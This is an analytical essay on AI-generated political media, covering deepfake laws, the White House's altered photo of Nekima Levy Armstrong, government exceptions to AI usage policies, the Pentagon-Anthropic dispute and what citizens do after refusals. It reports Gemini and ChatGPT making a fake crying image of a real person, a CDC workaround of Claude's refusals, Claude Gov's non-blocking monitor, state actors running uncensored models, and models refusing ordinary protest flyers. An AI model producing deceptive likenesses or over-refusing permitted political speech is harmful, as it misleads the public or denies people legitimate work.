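California's laws followed a dispute over a parody video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice described her as a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. Newsom signed the two bills that September, and Kohls sued immediately.

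AB 2839 covered deceptive election content that someone spread knowingly and with malice in the 120 days before a vote. It applied to pictures of candidates only if they were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves if they labelled them. Much like a consent rule, the law restricted attacks more than flattery. Satirists could also publish labelled fakes, but the label had to be as large as the biggest other text on the screen, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the whole picture.

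Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label reported fakes, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. By October 2025 Newsom was posting AI videos that portrayed Vance as a cartoonish oaf. CJR said this contradicted the spirit of the legislation Newsom had signed, although the videos were not advertisements.

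On paper, the European act demands more of officials than of ordinary citizens. It requires those who make deepfakes with AI, explicitly including public authorities, to disclose that they are artificial, but it exempts people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A commuter who posts a fake of his transport minister for fun therefore probably doesn't have to disclose it, while her ministry must disclose any deepfakes it makes. Professional satirists must disclose too, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The act also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Member states decide how far regulators may fine public bodies, so enforcement could be weak against public authorities even though the duty covers them most clearly.

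South Korea bans realistic AI pictures, video and sound for election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Before that period, a label is enough to make them legal. The ban applies to incumbents and challengers alike, but incumbents already get news coverage, so unknown candidates with small budgets lose more from it. So do satirists who cover the campaign.

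India's rules require platforms and AI services to label realistic synthetic media. They also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government. The government can use that provision to have a finished picture taken down quickly, whichever tool the citizen used, but not to make an AI company's model refuse a picture. Even a replacement rate of 100% is little help to a citizen whose picture is removed before people have seen it.

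Labelling laws like these also depend on someone recognising unlabelled fakes. California's separate AI Transparency Act now requires companies to offer free detection tools, but chatbots tested by the Brennan Center after it took effect still failed to spot AI-generated images. Both governments and citizens can exploit poor detection, and official posts without labels suggest that some governments are doing so.

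China requires synthetic content to carry visible labels and hidden metadata, and users must declare it when they post it. An earlier regulation, in force since January 2023, requires providers of face- and voice-editing services to prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice they are editing. The rule makes no exception for public officials, so in principle it gives them the same veto that Sora gave its users. Chinese officials hardly need this veto, because the state can also have the picture removed and, as in several other countries, arrest the person who made it.

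## How do governments use generative media in public?

An AI company's rule restricts a government only if someone in that government uses the company's product. Officials in several countries now publish AI-generated pictures and videos. Most of this material openly mocks or celebrates someone, and its makers expect viewers to know it is artificial. Some of it convincingly alters a real scene and carries no label. Governments also run campaigns that hide the state's role from readers.

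When a ministry posts a picture on its own account, everyone knows who is speaking, but outsiders can rarely establish which tool made the picture. In a covert campaign, the company that supplied the model can often see what its users did with it but has to work out who they were.

### Open mockery and celebration

The second Trump administration accounts for most of the documented cases. By October 2025 Poynter, a journalism institute, had counted at least 14 White House posts that used AI, according to PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested*. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) and the news site Common Dreams describe several posts from official accounts:

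| Date | Account | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | White House | A cartoon of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a convicted fentanyl trafficker, crying in handcuffs during her immigration arrest |
| April 2025 | White House | A poster of Trump and Vice President JD Vance as strongmen, with a Vance quotation about deportations |
| June 2025 | Department of Homeland Security | Alligators in immigration officers' caps outside a detention centre in the Florida Everglades |
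| July 2025 | White House | The official portrait of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, edited to show him crying |
| August 2025 | Department of Labor | An artificially aged recruitment poster for apprenticeships |

The main evidence that AI made these pictures is their appearance. The cartoon and the Vance poster, for instance, imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, a style then popular with users of AI image generators. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy programme MediaWise, said of such propaganda that "it's not designed to deceive the viewer".

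If he is right, company rules against deception and OpenAI's current consent rule would both allow most of it, no matter who asked for it. These rules would therefore do little to restrict a government that sticks to cartoons or a citizen who draws cartoons of the government.

Officials can also use pictures that other people have made. In February 2025 Trump posted an AI video of a rebuilt Gaza that showed skyscrapers, Elon Musk enjoying the local food and giant gold statues of Trump. The people who made it reportedly meant it as satire. Trump needed no model, contract or design staff, only an account with a very large audience. If an AI model's refusal had stopped the satirists from making the video, he could not have posted it. This complicates the simple formula for what each speaker keeps, which treats the state's output and the citizens' output as separate, because a government has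 more material to use when citizens can make more.

Other governments publish similar material. In September 2026 the Russian embassy in South Africa shared an AI-made selfie of Vladimir Putin with other leaders of BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie as use of artificial content spreads* (2026) describes the picture as part of a growing trend among public figures and institutions. Under a prior-consent rule like Sora's, Putin could approve a portrait of himself, but the embassy would have needed permission from everyone else in the group picture.

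Chinese state media have used AI for mockery. In April 2025 CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, released a song about the cost of American tariffs and labelled it AI-generated in the title. China's labelling rules did not take effect until that September, so CGTN evidently saw no harm in telling viewers.

### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

The White House's pictures of crying opponents became less recognizable as jokes over time. Basora-Gonzalez appeared in a cartoon. The picture of Gomez was an edited photograph, but the caption called him "Cryin' Jimmy". The January 2026 picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong looked like an ordinary news photograph.

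Levy Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer and a former president of the Minneapolis NAACP. On 18 January she helped lead a protest that interrupted a service at Cities Church in St. Paul, where one of the pastors was apparently also a local Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official. An ICE officer had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis eleven days earlier, and protests had spread across both cities.

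Federal agents arrested Levy Armstrong on 22 January, and her husband filmed the arrest. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes the video. When one agent held up a phone, she asked him not to record. "It's not going to be on Twitter," he told her, adding that the agents didn't want to create a false narrative.

That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest on X, showing Levy Armstrong in handcuffs with a neutral expression. About half an hour later the White House account posted an edited version with tears running down her face. The edit also darkened her skin, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In the caption, the White House called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

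NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that the picture had no watermark or other sign of editing. Vance and the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, reposted it, according to Blavity. X users wrote in an attached note that the picture was digitally altered.

Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, answered the critics on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." When reporters asked whether the photograph was altered, the press office sent them a link to that post, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* reports that CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale treated this as confirmation. The news agency AFP wrote more cautiously that Dorr "tacitly acknowledged" the change, in a report published by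 Khaleej Times as *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*.

Noem's original picture is public and proves the edit, however one interprets Dorr's words. Levy Armstrong also doesn't appear to cry at any point in her husband's video, which runs for more than seven minutes. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was there and described her as calm. EFF thinks the public might never have known the truth if Noem had not posted first. The husband's video would still have cast doubt on the edited picture, but the White House could have claimed that she cried after he stopped filming.

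Calling the picture a meme gave the White House a defence that satirists usually use. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thought the White House was trying to present the picture as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, although he found its purpose "much more ambiguous". Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, was more approving. He said people who spend a lot of time online would recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents might think it was real and ask them about it. Huamani (2026) quotes both men in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*.

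The same defence might work in court. Kushner called the picture defamation, but Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, was not sure that Levy Armstrong would win a lawsuit. In Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* he explains that the government could call the picture a parody, or too obviously false to count as a statement of fact. She would have to show that it damaged her reputation, which is hard because people expect someone under arrest to be upset. If the court considered her a public figure, she would also need to prove "actual malice". In *Hustler v. Falwell*, a similar defence protected a magazine that had mocked a famous preacher, and here it could protect a government that had mocked someone it was prosecuting.

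Lawyers disagreed about whether the picture would affect the criminal case. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence attorney, said some people might read the tears as a sign of guilt and that he would use the post as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, expected no dismissal and no serious penalty for the government. Both spoke to The Intercept for *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026). By November, the case over the church protest had grown to 38 defendants, and the court had held the first of four hearings on dozens of motions, many to dismiss charges, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026).

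### Which tool added the tears?

Nobody outside the White House has established how it made the edit. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI, though he could not tell how. AFP could not rule out ordinary editing software.

The best lead was SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into the output of its AI tools. Google tells people to ask its chatbot, Gemini, whether a picture contains one. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini first told the outlet's reporters that someone had likely made or modified the picture with Google's AI. Asked again a few hours later, it called the picture an authentic photograph and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. In a third test, it said the picture was not made with Google's AI.

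The second answer fits Noem's photograph, which the reporters had also uploaded for the first test, so Gemini may have mixed up the two pictures. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, later reported that the detector can confuse results within the same chat. Google could not reproduce the first answer, and its spokesperson eventually told The Intercept that she had nothing more to offer. Lead Stories notes that a detected watermark is normally strong evidence of AI use, but it isn't clear that Gemini ever detected one in this case. A missing watermark proves little, because another company's tool could have made the picture.

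Journalists tested whether publicly available tools would make such a picture. When a Gizmodo reporter asked several chatbots for the same edit, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT produced images of Levy Armstrong crying, but Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. Claude's response stated that it could not "add manipulated emotional expressions to photos of real people". xAI's Grok was out of service at the time. The New York Times, in a passage that EFF quotes, reported making "nearly identical" images with Gemini and Grok from Noem's original.

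These were informal tests of a single picture, but they showed that written rules did not determine what the tools would do. ChatGPT made the edit despite OpenAI's 2025 guidance on photographs of real people. The government also had no special advantage in making this picture. A White House staffer whose request Claude refused could have used Gemini, and so could anyone else with an internet connection. The White House's advantage was in publishing the picture with the authority of an official account and a repost from the vice president.

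If every company had enforced a rule like the one Claude gave, the White House would have lost more than most citizens, because they seldom need to add tears to a photograph of a stranger. But it might not have lost much, since it can afford a skilled designer to paint the tears by hand. Levy Armstrong's reply, which came out a day after the picture, needed no AI because her husband had a phone with him.

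### What Homeland Security's inventory shows

The following week the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, released an inventory of the commercial AI tools it uses. The entry on public affairs material lists Google's video generator Veo 3 and Adobe Firefly, which makes images, video and sound. The department estimates that it holds between 100 and 1,000 licences for them. Staff use Veo through Flow, a Google product for generating clips with dialogue and background noise and assembling them into whole videos.

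Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, a reprint from MIT Technology Review, calls the department's inventory the first concrete evidence that it makes public content with Google and Adobe's AI video generators. The inventory doesn't connect either product to any particular post. Adobe lets users mark a video as AI-generated, but sharing the video on other sites can remove the mark. The inventory doesn't cover the White House, so it can't help trace the Levy Armstrong picture.

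At least one government department with a large public affairs operation buys commercial products to generate media for the public. A rule that Google or Adobe builds into those products could therefore bind the department. If Google blocked Veo from showing real detainees in invented scenes, for example, the block would apply to an ICE press officer as well as to a student making a video against deportations.

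That holds only in principle, because a government contract may set different terms, and a vendor has to be willing to enforce its rules against a large customer. The inventory doesn't give more detail about how staff use the generators, so outsiders can't tell whether the products ever refuse their requests. It therefore only slightly weakens the premise that states can replace most of what the rules block. It shows that officials rely on ordinary commercial tools, but there is no documented case of them dropping an idea after a refusal, and a department that already pays two vendors can try the second when the first refuses.

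Pressure on the vendors might change how strictly they treat such a customer. More than 140 current and former Google employees and more than 30 from Adobe had been urging their companies to take a stand against ICE, and Google's leaders had made no statement. In October 2025, Google and Apple removed apps for tracking sightings of ICE officers from their stores, citing safety risks. Google was therefore supplying ICE's parent department with a video generator after withdrawing apps that some of ICE's opponents used. App-store decisions aren't AI content rules, and the safety risks may have been real, but together the two decisions give little reassurance that vendors will hold governments to their general terms.

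ICE's opponents also had plenty of AI video to watch. After the Minneapolis shootings, fabricated clips circulated of people yelling at ICE officers or throwing food in their faces. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told Huamani that most of the clips probably came from accounts chasing clicks, though some viewers opposed ICE and may have enjoyed them as "fan fiction". Any rules the video generators had did not stop the clips from reaching these viewers.

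### Campaigns that hide the government

Networks of pro-Kremlin websites were producing articles in bulk before generative AI became popular. At least one network has published more since its operators began using AI, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). For the same report, NPR and the rating company NewsGuard wrote 30 test questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed. All the stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The stories are evidence that the three states' campaigns remain active, but not that AI wrote them.

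AI companies can sometimes observe this work. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five covert operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. Outsiders have to trust the company's report because the logs are private. Still, these are the clearest cases of a vendor enforcing a rule against people working for a state. A ban on networks of fake accounts also barely restricts ordinary citizens, since hardly any run one. The operators can open new accounts or download an open-weight model, so enforcement probably delays them more than it stops them.

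### Party advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Senate Republicans' campaign committee, which made the AI video of James Talarico, had already defended a deepfake of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer in 2025, according to NOTUS. The committee is not part of the state, so its advertisements are evidence about rich private speakers.

The same person can move from campaign use to official use. In August 2024 Trump, then a candidate out of office, posted AI pictures of Kamala Harris as a communist dictator and of Taylor Swift fans supporting him. Those posts were campaigning. The White House pictures of 2025 look similar but are official use.

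Some AI rules, including Midjourney's and OpenAI's, apply to campaigning but not to government publicity. The Senate committee's videos clearly fall under such rules. A White House post about an arrested lawyer appears to fall outside them because it names no candidate or party, even though it promotes the governing party's immigration policy in an election year. A challenger has no government department whose work she can publicise. Rules on campaigning can therefore favour whoever is in office, even over a rich opponent, and even if the rules don't mention governments.

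## Do governments get AI models with fewer limits?

Several American agencies use AI models on looser terms than the public gets, and the companies have said so. But most of the known exceptions are for intelligence and military work, not the posters, posts and videos that the argument about expressive power concerns.

A government can escape a general rule by getting a special model, negotiating exceptions in a contract, running a model on its own machines or putting pressure on the vendor. A large company could in principle do the first three, but only a government can threaten a vendor with the force of law.

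### Special models

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security agencies. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that only people working in classified environments can use them. Intelligence analysts need models that will work with secret documents, but such models aren't necessarily more willing to write political attacks, and Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether Claude Gov is.

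Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't settle the question either, because the company wrote it for mainline models and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Readers therefore can't tell which parts apply to Claude Gov, or whether those parts include the passages about not helping people concentrate power illegitimately.

According to the court's order, the ordinary Claude comes with safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. If an officer used Claude Gov to write hundreds of fake letters from citizens, the model might refuse because of its training, but Anthropic couldn't notice or stop the officer.

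Agencies that use the ordinary product do run into refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard about this, it worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A company is unlikely to adjust a model for a volunteer who complains that her request for a protest flyer failed.

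This is the best-documented case of a government office getting past a refusal, and it concerned public health rather than propaganda. It also shows that a general rule can bind officials until someone makes an exception.

### Exceptions in contracts

In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. The company kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

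The exceptions later grew. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether the bans on disinformation and censorship still applied.

Other companies went further. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift ordinary users' guardrails for their Pentagon work by mid-February 2026, when their models ran only on its unclassified systems, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports. All three then made agreements covering classified systems:

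| Company | Permitted use | Control over the safety filters | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (February) | All lawful use | Not reported | A defence official |
| OpenAI (February) | All lawful purposes, with some limits on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
| Google (April) | All lawful use | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Press reports about the contract |

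The xAI terms come from Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) covers the Google terms, relying partly on the news site The Information, which saw more of the wording. The parties agreed that Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

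OpenAI has disclosed the most, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The company runs the model in its own cloud with its own filters and says it is not supplying a version with the "guardrails off". That is hard to reconcile with the report that it had agreed to remove the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, unless the earlier arrangement covered only unclassified work. Some of the contract's limits also add little to existing law. For example, it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control.

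The rest of the contract is secret. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told one critic that she didn't feel obliged to share the contract's language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the contract would clarify its terms. Both statements appear in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

None of the published wording mentions propaganda, political persuasion or pictures of real people. That omission may favour the government, because usage policies forbid many legal things, such as OpenAI's ban on realistic likenesses made without consent. A Pentagon press officer with a contract for "all lawful purposes" might be exempt from that rule, although OpenAI's filters could still block the picture. American law also leaves governments largely free to speak for themselves, as the Supreme Court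 held in a case about monuments in a Utah park. A vendor that accepts all lawful uses therefore gives up most of its grounds for objecting to official propaganda.

### Models that governments run themselves

A government that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to negotiate an exception. CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that spreads pro-Russian stories. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network runs its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 models instead of relying on Western AI services. The company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the network with support from Russian military intelligence.

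A vendor can't refuse CopyCop's requests, read its prompts or close its account, the way OpenAI closed the accounts of five covert operations in 2024. The network gives up some quality, since Llama 3 is far behind the best models of 2026, but filler for a fake local newspaper doesn't need the best model. CopyCop is strong evidence that people working for a state can replace what the rules block, but weaker evidence that they have an advantage over citizens, who can download the same models if they have the skill and hardware.

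Less is known about China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had used an older Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot intended for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not take back a downloaded copy. A few days later Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the prohibition.

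Another Chinese case did involve propaganda. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a status report suggesting the campaign had gone ahead anyway. This is a single case, known only through OpenAI, but it seems to fit the second premise's prediction that when a model refuses, people working for a state do the work by other means.

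### Pressure: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts.

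Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused. He explained that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the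 other that it was essential.

Neither of his objections concerned propaganda, though a ban on mass surveillance can still protect expressive power, because people may say less if they think the government is watching them. It is unclear from the record whether the restrictions Anthropic had agreed to drop included the ban on disinformation campaigns. If they did, even the company that resisted the Pentagon most had stopped insisting on the rule most relevant to expressive power.

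On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

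Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She found little sign of a real security fear. For example, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract that "I think we are very close here." Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the designation under one of the laws, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

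The Pentagon maintained that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as Michael put it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a point, since the second designation rested on a 2018 law and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it.

*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a restricted model failing during a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the judges noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon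 had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

The two courts saw the vendor's power differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court answered a similar argument by noting that the Pentagon will need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. A government with a special model therefore still depends on its supplier, unlike one that can retrain an open-weight model itself.

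On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

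### Did the pressure work?

The Pentagon's threats didn't change Anthropic's position, but they may have influenced its competitors. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's side acknowledged the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. But xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" before Hegseth's ultimatum, and all three had already loosened their rules for unclassified work. They also wanted the business, so it is hard to say how much the threats influenced them.

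Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* cites a contracting industry source who described a wider fear that the administration would disqualify firms over their past public positions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her view that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

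If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could make a similar threat against a vendor that insisted on enforcing its own rules on fakes or disinformation, at least if the Pentagon called the matter essential. Nobody has reported a dispute over such a rule. Still, the power to make the threat gives the Pentagon an advantage over even a rich private speaker such as a film studio, which can offer OpenAI money for looser terms but can't bar it from the military's supply chain.

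The dispute also shows that even the Pentagon can't replace a vendor instantly. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from, but an official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because competitors were behind in specialised government uses. However, specialised military software is much harder to replace than a picture.

### Do the exceptions help governments make propaganda?

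None of this evidence shows an official using a special model or a contractual exception to make public propaganda. A model on a classified network would be awkward to use for social media pictures. The Homeland Security inventory lists ordinary commercial video generators for public affairs work. Journalists recreated the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong with tools anyone can use, so officials don't seem to need an exception to make pictures like that one.

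An exception for the state may matter little if the state can already replace most of what the model refuses. In the earlier invented example with equal refusal rates, the state replaced 95% of what the model refused, and citizens' output was 77.5% of the state's. Giving the state a model that never refused would lower that figure only to 76.2%. If the state could replace only half of its refused requests, the same exception would lower the figure from about 92% to 76%. Exceptions therefore help officials with few designers, writers or other tools more than they help a big press office.

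The evidence doesn't rule out propaganda either. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful purposes" to apply to unclassified systems too, where its public affairs staff presumably do much of their work. Covert influence campaigns abroad are also possible, because their planners likely work on classified networks. Access to Claude Gov may also extend beyond national security. According to Lin's order, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver it to all three branches of government, although Anthropic's announcement limits the models to classified environments.

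Better disclosure could answer most of this question. Vendors could publish which clauses on likeness, persuasion, campaigning and deception they waive for government customers, and for which offices. An independent tester with access to both a public model and its government version could then send them the same political requests and publish their refusal rates. The results would show whether government models also "refuse less" when requests don't involve classified information.

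Even a large gap wouldn't prove that press offices use the looser model. Proving that would require governments to record which tool made each official picture or video, and under which contract. If nearly all of this material came from ordinary accounts, the exceptions would so far be irrelevant to public propaganda. The second premise would be considerably stronger if much of it came from accounts with waived rules. Covert campaigns would probably be left out of such a record, but an auditor with security clearance could check them without publishing the details.

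## What can citizens use when a model refuses?

Someone whose model refuses to write a protest flyer can ask another model, run one on her own computer, use ordinary editing software or write the flyer herself. No one seems to have tracked how many people do any of these after a refusal. Any estimate of how often citizens find a replacement is therefore a guess, based on what the alternatives require and what people have made with them.

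### Cost, skill and quality

| Alternative | Money | Skill | Quality | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Often free | None beyond the first request | About the same | The company can change its rules |
| Open-weight model at home | Free model, but a graphics card costs hundreds of dollars | Installing and adjusting software | Good for pictures, weaker for video | Needs a suitable computer |
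| Editing software | Free or a subscription | Weeks of practice for a convincing picture | High in skilled hands | Very slow for video |
| Writing or drawing by hand | Almost nothing | Low for a flyer, high for a caricature | Depends on the maker | Few people can draw a likeness |

Switching to another model works best for text, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote all of the Oversight Board's flyers and limericks. Switching is less certain to work for pictures, though Grok refused nobody in the Tow Center's test.

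Writing without a model matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Models refuse protest flyers more often than limericks, but a flyer is easier to write unaided because it needs only a grievance, a place and a time. An organiser who is fluent in the language might lose perhaps ten minutes, while one who barely speaks it would lose much more. However, almost nobody can make a realistic video without a model.

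For open-weight models, the main constraint is the graphics card's memory. An image model with 12 billion parameters, such as FLUX.1 from the German company Black Forest Labs, takes up 24 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts that to 6 gigabytes but somewhat reduces quality, and the software also needs working memory. Nvidia's 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti card launched at $429 in April 2025. Video takes longer to generate than images, and the Chinese company Alibaba says the smallest version of its Wan 2.1 video model needs about 8 gigabytes and takes about four minutes to make a rough five-second clip on an RTX 4090, a card that launched at $1,599. The rest of the computer costs extra, and people who own only a phone would have to rent a machine online.

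How often citizens replace a refused request depends on how many try an alternative and how many of those succeed. For text in English, nearly everyone who tries should succeed, so the uncertainty is in how many try, especially when the first model deflected the request instead of openly refusing it. Citizens might plausibly replace 40% to 80% of refused text requests, and the share could easily be lower for video. With the 34% refusal rate and the well-staffed state from the earlier worked example, that range would leave citizens' output 5% to 19% smaller relative to the state's, though a 5% loss would be hard to notice.

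### What amateurs made in November 2026

Parody videos of Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, drew millions of views in 2026. AFP's *Jensen Huang, meet Bollywood. AI parody clips of Nvidia ex-boss spark titters* (2026) reports that people made many of them in seconds from simple prompts, with tools such as Seedance 2.5, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Many of the clips carried no AI label.

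Huang is a businessman, but some of the clips also mocked people in power. In one, Donald Trump scolds him for giving a Chinese spy the "good AI chips". Another recasts a scene from *The Matrix* with Trump as the mentor and a woman who turns into Xi Jinping. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang built the AI meme machine. Now it's turning on him* that this clip had more than 7.7 million views within days. Midjourney once blocked pictures of Xi for all its users, so the clip is a small sign that one company's rule can achieve little when other tools are available.

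Mollman also describes how two of the makers worked. Peter Dedene, a Belgian software engineer, was reading the news in bed when he used an open-source tool to put Huang's face into footage of another executive's affair. His video got nearly seven million views in less than a week. Thomas Unise, an AI consultant in Minneapolis, said it took him about five minutes to find photographs of Huang and insert him into a music video.

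These people needed no staff and hardly any time, which is good evidence against a low replacement rate. But an engineer and an AI consultant aren't typical citizens, and press coverage features people who succeeded and leaves out those who gave up after a refusal. The tools were also available to people with other aims. AFP found several pro-China accounts spreading synthetic material about the scandal, including a fabricated recording of Huang's wife defending the alleged spy.

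### Opposition groups and synthetic speakers

Some opponents of governments have used AI to speak without revealing who they are, which they can't do with pens or editing software. Venezuela's government cracked down on critics after the disputed election of July 2024. Rueda (2024) reported in *Venezuelan journalists use AI to avoid government scrutiny* that police arrested eleven media workers in about a month, and that many journalists stopped signing their work or showing their faces. Connectas, a journalism organisation in Colombia, helped Venezuelan outlets start a newscast with two AI-generated presenters, El Pana ("the friend") and La Chama ("the girl"). Journalists wrote the scripts, and about 20 independent news sites posted the videos on social media.

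The AI presenters protected the journalists but did less to help them reach people. The government had blocked more than 60 sites belonging to news and human rights organisations, and one editor told Rueda that most Venezuelans needed a VPN to read her site. Government-sponsored campaigns had also used AI anchors a year earlier, to spread false news, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024).

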